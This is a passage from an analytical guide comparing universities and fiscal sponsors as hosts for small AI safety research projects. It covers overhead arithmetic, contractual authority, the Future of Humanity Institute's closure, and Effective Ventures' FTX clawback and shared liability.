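In February 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, cited these low private rates when it announced that it would pay every university 15% for indirect costs, even on grants already under way. Universities answered that foundations let them count as direct costs many expenses that federal rules treat as indirect, and that they can afford foundation grants only alongside federal ones that pay closer to the full cost.

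A federal judge in Boston blocked the NIH cap, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026. Since 2018, Congress's spending laws had barred the NIH from abandoning negotiated rates. Judges also struck down 15% caps that the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense tried to impose in 2025. The rulings kept negotiated rates in force, but an executive order of August 2025 directs agencies to favour applicants with lower indirect rates, other things being equal. University associations have proposed a new system that would itemise more of the costs.

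The dispute affects a lab funded by private AI safety grants mostly indirectly, because its funders set their own limits on overhead. If federal payments fell, a university would have less money to cover the shortfall on a grant that caps overhead at 10%, and might refuse such grants or charge for office space. A professor who is also applying for federal money should ask the research office which rate applies on the day she submits.

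### What is left of $500,000

Suppose a donor offers $500,000 in total, and the project must pay the host's charge out of that sum.

| Arrangement | Host's charge | Left for the project |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, 5% of revenue | $25,000 | $475,000 |
| Sponsor, 7% of spending | $32,710 | $467,290 |
| Sponsor, 10% of revenue | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Sponsor, 14% of revenue | $70,000 | $430,000 |
| University, 10% cap on indirect costs | $45,455 | $454,545 |
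| University, 50% rate, every cost in the base | $166,667 | $333,333 |
| University, 50% rate, $100,000 of costs outside the base | $133,333 | $366,667 |

With a revenue fee, the project multiplies the award by one minus the rate. With a spending fee or an indirect cost rate, it divides the award by one plus the rate, so $500,000 divided by 1.5 leaves $333,333. If some costs fall outside the base, the sum becomes

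direct costs = (award + rate × excluded costs) ÷ (1 + rate).

If a $650,000 award includes $100,000 of tuition and equipment that is exempt from a 50% overhead rate, the other $550,000 covers $366,667 of direct costs and the overhead on them. The project then has $466,667 to spend on direct costs, about $33,000 more than if overhead applied to every cost, but this helps only if it needs tuition and equipment.

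If the funder defines its 10% cap as a share of the whole award, the university takes $50,000 instead of $45,455. Either way, the funder's cap matters far more than the choice of host. At the same university, a cap raises what the project keeps from $333,333 to about $455,000, a difference of more than $120,000, while the cheapest and most expensive sponsors in the table are $45,000 apart.

A donor can also offer a fixed budget for the research and pay indirect costs on top. The project then keeps its full budget whatever the host's rate, and the donor pays more if the rate is higher. A study with $500,000 of direct costs would cost the donor $750,000 at a 50% rate and $550,000 at 10%, so the donor may care about the rate even when the team does not.

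### Costs and subsidies outside the rate

The university's share buys some things that a sponsored project must pay for separately, most obviously office space. If the three researchers rent desks at $500 a month each, they spend $18,000 a year. That reduces the $467,290 left after a 7% spending fee to $449,290, which is less than the $454,545 left by a university with a 10% cap. The university's share also covers journal subscriptions, shared computing and an ethics board that can review experiments on human volunteers. A team that works from home and reads open-access papers benefits much less.

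A capped grant also leaves the university with a shortfall, by the university's own accounting. At a 50% rate, $454,545 of direct spending carries $227,273 of indirect costs, of which the funder pays $45,455. The remaining $181,818 has to come from tuition, endowment income, the state or other grants. That figure probably overstates the true loss, because the university would have paid some of these costs, such as heating the building, without the grant. But the shortfall still gives a department reason to hesitate over a large capped grant, or to ask the professor to pay for desks and computing support out of the grant's direct budget. A funder may object if it finds the same costs counted as both direct and indirect.

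The university often also subsidizes the project through the professor's time. An American university normally pays her salary for the academic year, so a private grant may cover only her summer months or none of her pay, even if she supervises the project all year. In a fiscally sponsored project, someone who gave that much time would usually expect the project to pay her.

University costs rise when a grant supports a doctoral student, because the grant may have to pay a stipend, health insurance and tuition. Tuition alone can reach tens of thousands of dollars a year at a private university. Universities don't charge indirect costs on tuition, but it still comes out of the award. Some departments waive it or pay part of it, especially if the student teaches.

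Sponsored projects also have hidden costs. Employers pay payroll taxes and benefits on top of salaries, so the researchers cannot simply divide $467,290 by three to work out their pay. In the Field Scan, 73% of sponsors that do more than Model C provided general liability insurance for their projects, so a project has to check whether its sponsor does. An employer of record abroad adds a monthly charge for each worker, which a sponsor may include in its fee or pass on to the project. Currency exchange can cost a few per cent when an American host pays a team in Europe.

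BERI does not charge university groups for its help, and the groups also avoid paying their university's indirect costs on whatever BERI buys for them.

### When independence becomes cheaper

A sponsor's fee grows with the project's budget, as the City of Chicago pointed out in a 2014 guide for community groups, while many costs of running a charity stay roughly the same. At some size the two are equal:

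break-even budget = fixed yearly cost of independence ÷ fee rate.

If administration costs an independent project $80,000 a year and a sponsor charges 8% of the budget, the sponsor is cheaper for budgets below $1 million ($80,000 ÷ 0.08). This break-even point depends heavily on the $80,000, which is an assumption made up of perhaps $50,000 for a half-time operations manager, $15,000 for accountants, and $15,000 for insurance, legal advice, software and state registrations.

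| Yearly cost of independence | At a 5% fee | At an 8% fee | At a 14% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $800,000 | $500,000 | $286,000 |
| $80,000 | $1.6 million | $1 million | $571,000 |
| $120,000 | $2.4 million | $1.5 million | $857,000 |

The closest thing to a published estimate comes from Social Impact Commons, which claims that nonprofits with budgets under $2 million would save about half their overhead by joining a sponsor. If the sponsor's fee were 10%, independence would cost about 20% of the budget, or $100,000 for a charity that spends $500,000. That is the same order of magnitude as the $80,000. However, Social Impact Commons exists to support fiscal sponsors, and its claim covers nonprofits of every kind, many of which need more administration than three researchers do. The claim also treats overhead as a share of the budget. If overhead rose in proportion to the budget,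 there would be no break-even point below $2 million.

For most projects, part of the cost of independence is fixed and part rises with each new employee and grant. If independence costs $80,000 plus 2% of the budget, an 8% fee exceeds the variable part by 6% of the budget, so the break-even rises to about $1.33 million. The break-even is also higher with sponsors that lower their rates for larger projects. Social Good Fund charges 8% on the first $500,000 of a year's revenue, 7% on the next $500,000 and 6% on the next $500,000. A project with $1 million would pay $75,000 there, which is less than a flat $80,000 for independence, and the break-even would be about $1.08 million.

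Dovetail, an AI safety project, is an example near the threshold. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list includes $1,019,000 for Dovetail, payable to Anti Entropy. At SparkWell's published 7%, the fee would be about $71,000. If Dovetail spends the money in one year, that is close to the assumed $80,000 cost of running its own charity. If the grant lasts two years, the fee would still be $71,000, but running its own charity would cost $160,000. The formula therefore uses a yearly budget, and a team that has just received a large grant should divide it by the number of years it will last before comparing.

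The formula leaves out the one-off costs of founding a charity and of leaving a sponsor, as well as the time someone spends making sure the administrative tasks get done. In a small charity that person is usually the director, who may also be the best researcher. If she earns $150,000 and spends a fifth of her time on administration, that adds $30,000 a year to the $80,000 and raises the break-even at an 8% fee to $1.375 million.

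The three researchers are far from all of these thresholds. Even a 14% fee on a $100,000 budget is only $14,000, and they could not buy a year of payroll, accounting, insurance and legal advice on their own for much less.

### Does the support save time?

Sponsors advertise saved time at least as much as price, and the claim that they save projects time seems plausible. Ashgro received about $4.2 million for 18 projects in 2024, an average of $233,000 each, so a fee of 5% to 10% would have been between $11,600 and $23,300 per project. Few projects could hire even a half-time bookkeeper for that. Together they could pay for full-time administrators who already know how to do things like pay a contractor in Melbourne.

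Rethink Priorities publishes the most detailed record of what a host does for its projects. By the end of 2025, its five-person team had supported 15 projects, which had spent $19.7 million in direct costs, or about $1.3 million each. The team had finished 16 hiring rounds for them and brought 114 people onto their staff, 42 of whom it had recruited itself. It had also obtained 32 visas in Britain and the US and run 20 events. The visas are the strongest evidence of the host's value, because a team with no legal entity cannot sponsor a visa. However, the record leaves out the number of failed applications. It also doesn't show how much time the host saved projects, which might have spent 20 hours or 200 on a hiring round without it.

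Leaders of two former Rethink Priorities projects say it saved them time. Jaime Sevilla, who leads the AI trends research group Epoch, wrote that it had "freed hundreds of hours of work" during recent hiring rounds. Chris Akin of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote that its help let Apollo start "far more quickly than we could have on our own". Ashgro's home page, *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, includes similar praise from the coordinator of AISafety.info and from Jesse Hoogland, who leads the research group Timaeus.

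If Sevilla's "hundreds" means 300 hours and an hour of his staff's time costs $75, the hiring help saved $22,500. A 14% fee reaches that amount on about $161,000 of revenue. For a larger project, the fee would exceed the savings from hiring help, and payroll, visas, compliance and an earlier start would have to make up the difference. An earlier start could easily be worth more than all the hours saved, but neither Sevilla nor Akin estimated its value.

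Both statements are weak evidence, even if sincere. Rethink Priorities chose which clients to quote and printed the quotes on a page meant to attract new clients, so a client unhappy with slow reimbursements would not appear there. Each speaker also had only one experience to draw on and could only guess what working without the sponsor would be like. They may have wanted to be gracious to people who had helped them. The quotes are also undated. Timaeus had its own legal entity to receive its Survival and Flourishing Fund grant in 2025, so Hoogland's praise for Ashgro as "our fiscal sponsor" seems to describe an arrangement that has since changed.

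The statements from Epoch and Apollo carry a little more weight because both have left Rethink Priorities and no longer depend on its goodwill for their payroll. Both went on to raise substantial money, and the 2026 list includes grants payable to each of them directly. Their later fundraising is consistent with the claim that sponsorship helped them start, but it is equally consistent with the sponsor picking strong projects, since it accepts only about one in thirteen.

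A fair test would compare similar projects with and without a sponsor and record how many hours each spent on administration, or at least survey every former client instead of a chosen few. BERI's survey of the people it had helped was a step towards this. The three researchers could get part of the answer by asking a sponsor how many days it usually takes to pay an invoice and to put a new employee on the payroll, then asking a project that has left the same questions.

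## Who decides: hiring, spending and research direction

How quickly a host pays an invoice depends partly on how many people have to approve it. The host legally has the final say over the money, but a project's leader may choose the staff, budget and research for years without being refused. The host's legal power tends to matter only when the two disagree, and by then it is late to negotiate over it.

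### Six decisions

Published documents show how hosts formally divide authority. Social Impact Commons' *'Model A' Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement Template* (2023) is a model contract for comprehensive sponsorship (Model A). The Council on Foundations' *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement* (2026), written for community foundations, is the equivalent for pre-approved grant sponsorship (Model C). A university has internal rules instead of a contract. The University of Oxford's include its financial regulations, *Council Regulations 1 of 2010* (2010), and a guide for departments, *Arranging delegations of authority*.

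| Decision | Model A template | Model C template | Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to hire | The project director and the sponsor must both agree; the sponsor is the employer | The project hires its own staff and tells the sponsor when key people change | The university is the employer; a department needs written authority from the central personnel office to issue contracts |
| What to buy | The director approves, and the sponsor signs and pays | The project buys what it needs within a budget the sponsor has approved | The academic asks, and an authorised signatory approves |
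| Which grants to seek | The director leads; the sponsor signs the grant agreement | The sponsor approves each funder in advance and signs the agreement | The department approves the budget, and the research office signs |
| What to publish | The project decides, but the sponsor must approve fundraising appeals and legally risky texts | The sponsor may review all publicity about the project before release | Authors keep the copyright in their books and articles |
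| Who owns the work | The sponsor, during the agreement | Usually the project | The university claims inventions and some software |
| Who may end the arrangement | Either side, with 60 days' notice | Either side, with 30 or 60 days' notice | The university |

Suppose the three researchers want to hire a fourth. Under the Model A template, either the sponsor or the project director, who runs the project day to day, can block a candidate. Under the Model C template, the researchers' own company hires alone, but if the new salary is a material change to the budget, the sponsor must accept the change in writing first. At Oxford, a professor would normally choose the candidate with an appointment panel, and the university would set the grade and terms.

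The Model A director's own job is less secure. The sponsor may replace her after seeking advice from the project's steering committee, which signs the agreement on the project's behalf, but the sponsor need not follow that advice.

Buying computing time is simpler. Under Model A, neither the director nor the sponsor can commit the project's money without the other. Under Model C, the company makes its own purchases, though the sponsor can hold back further payments until it is satisfied with the paperwork. At Oxford, a department may let its staff approve purchases within limits. Under the 2023 version of the regulations, the head of a department could commit up to £100,000 of ordinary spending, the board of an academic division up to £1 million, and a central committee up to £5 million. Separate rules govern research project approvals. The university amended the regulations four times between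 August 2025 and August 2026, so the limits may have changed.

Although a Model C project is legally separate, its sponsor supervises some things more closely than a Model A sponsor does. Under both templates, the sponsor must approve the wording of any appeal for money. A Model C sponsor must also approve each funder the researchers' company wants to approach, and it may review any publicity about the project. A Model A sponsor needs to approve the project's other publications only if they might misdescribe the sponsorship, defame somebody, or breach copyright or privacy law. If the researchers wanted to announce that a named company's model had hidden its abilities, the risk of a defamation claim would involve the sponsor under either contract.

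One likely reason for the difference is that a Model A sponsor already employs the staff and runs the accounts, while a Model C sponsor has fewer ways to show that it is in control. Another is that Social Impact Commons wanted a contract that was fair to projects, while the Council on Foundations was writing for foundations with a local reputation to protect. A sponsor that specialises in AI safety may use looser or stricter terms than either.

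At Oxford, a head of department can turn down a grant that a professor has nearly secured. The department must approve the budget, including any gap between the full cost of the research and what the funder will pay. Oxford handles gifts differently, reviewing every proposed donation of £20,000 or more for acceptability, which would include the $100,000 for the three researchers. Under the regulations, the fundraising office must also take special care when a gift depends on a particular person doing the work.

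Ownership matters most to a team that writes software. Under Model A, the sponsor holds the copyright, the project's name and its web accounts while the agreement lasts. The Model C template leaves all of these with the project, although a sponsor can choose a clause that ties the property to the project's charitable purposes. Under its intellectual property statute, the University of Oxford claims inventions, as well as databases or software that might reasonably have commercial value. It does not claim the copyright in books and articles unless it commissioned them. According to *Oxford's intellectual property policy*, the rules also cover visitors who work there. The three researchers would therefore own their paper, but the university might own the code they used to test the models, unless it agreed in writing to waive its claim.

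The Model A and Model C templates both give a project some protection if the relationship ends. A Model A steering committee can recommend another charity to take over, and the sponsor must judge in good faith whether that charity is capable of running the project. Under Model C, the sponsor decides at its discretion where the leftover money goes, but the project has a contract and a notice period. A university research centre usually has neither, because it is part of the university.

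### Rethink Priorities' promise to founders

Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* says that founders of sponsored projects "maintain autonomy and decision-making authority". But Rethink Priorities puts project staff on its own payroll, and US law requires a sponsor in that position to control the project. On Nonprofit Law Blog's strict reading, people outside the sponsor should not raise money for a Model A project, manage it or direct it, except as the sponsor's authorised agents. Taken literally, the promise of autonomy conflicts with this requirement.

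Founders can run their project while the sponsor keeps final control if the founders' authority is delegated. A hospital, for example, lets its surgeons decide how to operate but can still suspend one of them. In an earlier call for projects, Rethink Priorities promised founders this kind of authority, with conditions. It kept "fiduciary oversight", meaning responsibility for seeing that the money serves its charitable purpose. Projects had to obey the law, the sponsorship agreement and Rethink Priorities' employment practices, particularly its policies on harassment and conflicts of interest.

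A founder could switch experiments, hire the candidate she liked best or publish an unwelcome result without asking Rethink Priorities. But if she tried to hire her husband at twice the normal salary, it would need the power to stop her.

The agreement matters more than the sponsor's advertising. If the sponsor gave up any right to intervene, it would put donors' tax deductions at risk. It is safer to limit when and how the sponsor can intervene, as the Social Impact Commons template does. Under that template, the project makes its own strategic decisions, and the sponsor supports them unless they break its written policies, threaten its tax exemption or expose it to undue legal, regulatory or reputational risk. Before intervening, the sponsor must talk to the project's director and try in good faith to act on the director's recommendations.

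"Undue risk" can be read broadly, and the sponsor decides what it covers. The clause therefore protects founders more from a hasty veto than from one the sponsor is determined to make.

Rethink Priorities has good reason to keep its word, since it needs to attract founders and its staff are unlikely to know a project's subject better than the project's own team does. But a new director could use the same legal powers differently. Founders considering joining can ask when Rethink Priorities last refused a hire or a payment, and why.

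### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding. It studied humanity's long-term prospects and became one of the first academic institutes to research the risks of advanced AI. It had about 40 staff just before the COVID-19 pandemic.

The fullest account of what went wrong is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, who joined as a researcher in 2006, wrote it from his own perspective and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The faculty's side is largely missing. The journalist Tom Ough later interviewed many of the people involved, though again mostly from the institute, for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. He is less protective of FHI than Sandberg.

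FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which handled its money and appointments, so FHI could not hire without the faculty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The gift behind the second grant was then the largest in the faculty's history, but FHI never spent a large part of it. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments and the hiring freezes that followed.

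The faculty also influenced whom FHI could hire. FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers whose discipline belonged to another faculty. Hiring rules favoured people with conventional academic careers, which in some cases stopped it from hiring candidates from under-represented groups. Sandberg does not describe anyone in the faculty forbidding a research topic, but a director who can hardly appoint a senior computer scientist has less freedom to choose what the institute studies.

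FHI's staff invented a joke unit of administrative work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many to get one small grant into the institute's account in the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. At two minutes an email, that is about ten hours of work. The staff presumably remembered the case because it was extreme.

Ough gives a more serious example. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19. A donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world, but this never happened. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid for outside software engineers.

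In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and reports that FHI occasionally negotiated an exception. Lead researchers and many of the junior staff left over the next few years, including the group that became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. FHI gave the same sequence of events in its closing statement and blamed "administrative headwinds" in the faculty.

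### Why Oxford closed it

Oxford has never publicly given a reason for the closure. In a statement for *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, it called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. In a statement to Ough, it added only that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of capacity to manage the institute. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment.

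The explanation FHI's staff favour is faculty bureaucracy. It accounts well for the unspent grant and the 308 emails, but less well for the closure, because the institute had grown from a handful of people to about 40 inside the same university. Slow paperwork can explain a delayed appointment but not a freeze, which someone has to decide to impose. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the restrictions were meant to throttle FHI, though none of them had seen the discussion that led to the decision.

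A poor fit with the faculty explains more of the timing of the freeze. According to Ough, FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and it employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". This tension should increase as an institute grows, and the freeze came about two years after the £13.3 million grant. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on very large questions but in a more conventional academic style, was still in the same faculty when Ough's article appeared in November 2024. The comparison is weak, though, because it rests on one institute, which may have been easier to deal with.

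FHI's own conduct made matters worse, even by the account of people sympathetic to it. Sandberg admits that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics" and made serious missteps in communicating with the rest of the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough lists are small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty had to pay the monthly bill for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled.

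Two larger episodes also hurt FHI's relationship with Oxford. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, which staff say was badly received. When the senior researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he wrote a letter criticising Bostrom for delegating poorly and putting his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought this set FHI back administratively by about a year. Admissions like these deserve more weight than FHI's complaints about the faculty, because the people making them had reason to defend the institute.

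In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email to a mailing list in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Oxford suspended him and barred him from contacting his colleagues while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says he later asked the university whether the email had played a part in the closure and was told it had not, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

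The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. The email could still have influenced the faculty's decision on contracts, made within a few months of Bostrom's return. The suspension also kept the director away for about seven months when FHI badly needed someone to negotiate for it. Cherwell lists other controversies, including the institute's association with effective altruism, a movement whose best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed a large fraud. That fraud came to light in late 2022, so it cannot explain the freeze either.

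The most likely explanation is that FHI outgrew a faculty built for a different kind of work and neglected its relationship with that faculty, which might have made up for the mismatch. The faculty controlled appointments and fundraising, so it was then able to shrink the institute without ruling on its research. Testimony from the faculty could change this explanation, particularly on how much work FHI caused the faculty's administrators.

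FHI's senior staff considered several ways out: hiring a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom led the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. All the options within Oxford needed the university's consent. A project under the Model A template could have given 60 days' notice and proposed a new host, although its old sponsor would still have had to accept the choice.

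### What Oxford provided

FHI could have left without Oxford's approval, but its staff valued the connection, which had brought in much of the institute's funding, and were reluctant to give it up. Bostrom won his first funding by making his case to the university's fundraising office, which was dealing with the entrepreneur James Martin. Martin's gift created what is now the Oxford Martin School, which gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million over the next few years. By Sandberg's count, the school supplied 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016.

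The university also gave FHI opportunities that a small charity would have struggled to get. In its early years, FHI took part in a research project funded by the European Union and shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, whose interests overlapped with its own. It later won a €2 million grant from the European Research Council. It could fund doctoral students from law, engineering, computer science, medicine and zoology. Being part of Oxford could also give a new institute with unusual questions credibility with government departments.

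Short contracts gave FHI some control over its own staff. Dismissing people at Oxford was so difficult that FHI hired researchers for two or three years at a time and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. This let it take chances on unusual candidates, but it also left the institute with no permanent staff to carry it on when the faculty stopped renewing contracts.

Oxford did not turn against the subject either. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at FHI, went on to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. The school's AI Governance Initiative, which sits outside the philosophy faculty, was receiving new grants in 2025.

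The clearest case of a similar centre that has lasted is Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which began in 2012 and was still operating in 2026, two years after FHI closed. Its first executive director was Ó hÉigeartaigh, the administrator who thought FHI uncooperative, and Sandberg calls it and FHI "sibling institutes". Its survival is good evidence that a university can house this work for a long time, but weaker evidence about what working there is like, since a centre can last for years while its staff wait months for each appointment. A team thinking of joining such a centre could ask how long its last three appointments took, from the grant's arrival to the person's first day of work.

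## Shared liability inside one host

Under comprehensive sponsorship (Model A), the sponsor and its projects are one legal person, so anyone with a claim against one project brings it against the sponsor, which owns every project's funds. A small charity that hosts a dozen projects may find it harder than a university to keep one project's problems from affecting the others. When Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, the university's other research groups kept their money.

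Suppose the three researchers have $60,000 left at a sponsor with nine other projects. One of those projects accidentally publishes a company's confidential data, and the company wins $1 million in court. The insurer pays $600,000 and the sponsor has $150,000 of its own, so it is $250,000 short. The only other money in its accounts is what donors gave for the ten projects. The researchers did nothing wrong, but a court now has to decide whether the company can take their $60,000, and they still rely on a sponsor that may be unable to pay its bookkeeper.

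The position is different under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Whom the company would sue | Money at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | The sponsor | The sponsor's own money, and possibly other projects' funds |
| Pre-approved grant sponsorship (Model C) | The careless project's own company | That company's money; other projects are at risk only if the sponsor itself fails |
| Subsidiary owned by the sponsor (Model L) | Usually the subsidiary | Usually only what the subsidiary holds |
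| University | The university | In law, much of what it owns; in practice, a tiny part |

Under Model C, the researchers' main worry is that the sponsor could become insolvent. If that happened after it paid the first $45,000 instalment, the researchers' company would normally keep that money but might struggle to collect the other $45,000.

A university has the same legal weakness as a Model A sponsor because its labs are all part of one legal entity. But it has far larger reserves, more insurance and its own lawyers, so a claim against one lab is unlikely to stop another lab's payroll. It cannot protect a lab whose donor fails. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, some researchers at leading universities lost money that FTX's charitable arm had promised them, and others tried to repay grants before anyone ordered them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the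 American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023).

### What a restricted fund protects

If the researchers' $60,000 is a restricted fund, the sponsor may not spend it on another project's lawyers, and a state attorney general can take action if it does.

Protection against outsiders is less certain, and in the US it depends on state law and how the donor made the gift. If the sponsor holds the money in trust, bankruptcy law normally keeps it out of the pool that pays creditors. A project has a weaker case if the donor's letter created only a contractual promise, or if the sponsor mixed the money with other funds and nobody can trace it. Even if creditors cannot take the money, a court may freeze it while deciding the matter.

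Under English law, too, creditors' access to a charity's assets depends on whether the assets are held in trust. In 2011 the High Court held that creditors could claim the Wedgwood Museum's pottery collection because the museum's charity owned it outright. The debt was a pension deficit that had built up almost entirely among workers at the pottery company. The museum was liable because a handful of its own staff belonged to the same scheme.

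The accounts of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of linked charities that hosted many projects in AI safety and effective altruism, show an example of this. Its British charity, EV UK, bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, in 2022 as an events venue, with £17 million from what is now Coefficient Giving, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). In the year to June 2025, EV UK wrote off £8.6 million of the building's value. The loss properly fell on its unrestricted funds, not the projects' restricted funds.

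EV UK had little left to absorb another loss. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) lists £11.7 million in restricted funds and £62,563 in free reserves, which are funds that are neither restricted by donors nor tied up in property. EV UK's policy was to hold at least six months of operating costs, and the trustees reported that it held about twelve, but nearly all of that was the projects' restricted money. The free reserves would have covered about two days of the same costs. EV UK raised about £6 million by selling the manor that November, but a charity cannot sell such a property quickly to meet payroll.

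The accounts also show that a restricted fund is usually an entry in the books, not a separate bank account. EV UK had £10 million in the bank, less than its restricted funds. Money it was owed made up the difference.

### How Effective Ventures grew

EV began in 2011 as a legal home for 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. By November 2022 its two charities, EV UK and EV US, hosted about a dozen projects with a combined budget of over $100 million. The projects included BlueDot Impact, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Longview Philanthropy, EA Funds (the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund), and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which organises conferences and supports local groups. EV itself was called the Centre for Effective Altruism until shortly before then, which still confuses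 people. EV UK was the sole member of EV US, and so controlled it, until December 2022.

EV's management had not kept up with its growth. EV UK's income tripled from £18.6 million to £55.7 million in the year to June 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024). Neither charity had a chief executive, so part-time trustees made executive decisions for all the projects. EV's only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered the work in Britain, while EV US had no full-time lawyer. EV had no policy for what to do if one project ran out of money or endangered the others.

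In 2022 some EV projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. If a project spends $400,000 of a $1 million pledge before the donor pays anything, the sponsor covers it from its general funds, in effect lending the project the money. If the donor then goes bankrupt, nobody repays the loan. EV's projects put each other at risk this way without any lawsuit, and a simple rule against spending pledged money before it arrived would have prevented it.

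### The clawback

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The bankruptcy estate, which collects a failed company's assets to repay creditors, can demand the return of gifts the company made, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. This is called a clawback. An estate can often recover a gift if the company was insolvent when it gave the money and received nothing of comparable value in return, which is true of most charitable donations from a company that is about to fail.

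EV hired the law firm Mintz to investigate whether its people had known of the fraud. Mintz interviewed dozens of them, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that any had. The finding helped EV's reputation more than its defence against the clawback.

In December 2023, EV announced that its two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022 (Robinson, *EV updates*, 2023). The British regulator's report gives a repayment of $4,246,503.16 because the regulator has authority only over EV UK. The $22.54 million difference matches the EV US settlement in the American court filings.

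More details came out in an online forum discussion after Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, drew attention to those filings. FTX and its affiliates had also given EV US about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, which the estate agreed not to pursue. The 2022 money was mostly for CEA and Longview, with $2.5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for teenagers, and about $750,000 each for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can. But the claim was against EV US as a whole, including projects that had received none of the money.

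Those projects did not have to contribute. According to *EV updates*, all the settlement money came either from FTX or from original donors who knew of the payment and supported it. EV did not name any such donor, but Habryka guessed that it was Open Philanthropy. The case does not show whether a court would have let the estate take other projects' restricted funds, because EV avoided the question with help from at least one donor who was willing to see a gift go to FTX's creditors. A small sponsor cannot count on having such a donor.

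The Mintz investigation and related legal work also cost more than $750,000, not counting staff time. EV UK's professional fees were £1.7 million in the year to June 2024 and £514,000 the year after, though these covered much besides FTX, including separating the projects. The trustees met twice a week for months, and EV restricted what staff at every project could say in public about FTX.

Shared costs can also reach projects through overhead. EV UK charges its projects' restricted funds for their use of central services. The accounts do not show that it passed any FTX costs on to projects this way, but a sponsor whose legal costs rise can raise these charges without misusing restricted funds.

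### The regulator's findings

EV UK reported FTX's bankruptcy eight days later to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. EV UK held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. The Commission opened a formal inquiry in December 2022 and published its findings seventeen months later in *Charity Inquiry* (2024).

The Commission said EV UK's trustees had "acted diligently and quickly" in response to the collapse. They had set the FTX money aside, taken independent legal advice, and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency, which a British charity may need before it handles money that could be the proceeds of crime.

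The Commission was more critical of EV UK's earlier governance. The charity had financial procedures but did not follow or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. One trustee, Nick Beckstead, was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another, the philosopher Will MacAskill, was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. It was not always clear whether they were acting for the charity or for its donor. EV UK did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Both men resigned from the board during the inquiry.

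The inquiry also covered an older safeguarding incident, unrelated to FTX, that involved a different trustee. Hosted projects share this kind of exposure too, because an inquiry into one trustee's conduct takes up the time of the board that supervises all of them.

Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of no wrongdoing. That description is fair, but a project choosing a host would care at least as much about the weak controls.

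### Why EV decided to close

In November 2023 EV UK's trustees decided to move every project into its own legal entity and take on no new ones, and EV US did the same. Robinson later explained that most of the projects wanted to leave, and that separate organisations would not share each other's legal, financial and reputational risks. Robinson also said that a charity with a lot of money is a more attractive target for a lawsuit, and that the trustees had too little time for each project even though they spent far more time than usual on their duties.

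The projects also differed in how much risk they would accept. A fund that passes on other people's donations has reason to be cautious, while a project that campaigns in public may accept more controversy. A single policy will be too strict for one and too loose for the other. EV had never told projects how much risk it was willing to take, so its stricter rules after the collapse surprised them.

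Some outsiders suspected that the regulator had forced the decision. EV UK's chief executive, Rob Gledhill, denied it, and the Commission's report contains no such instruction.

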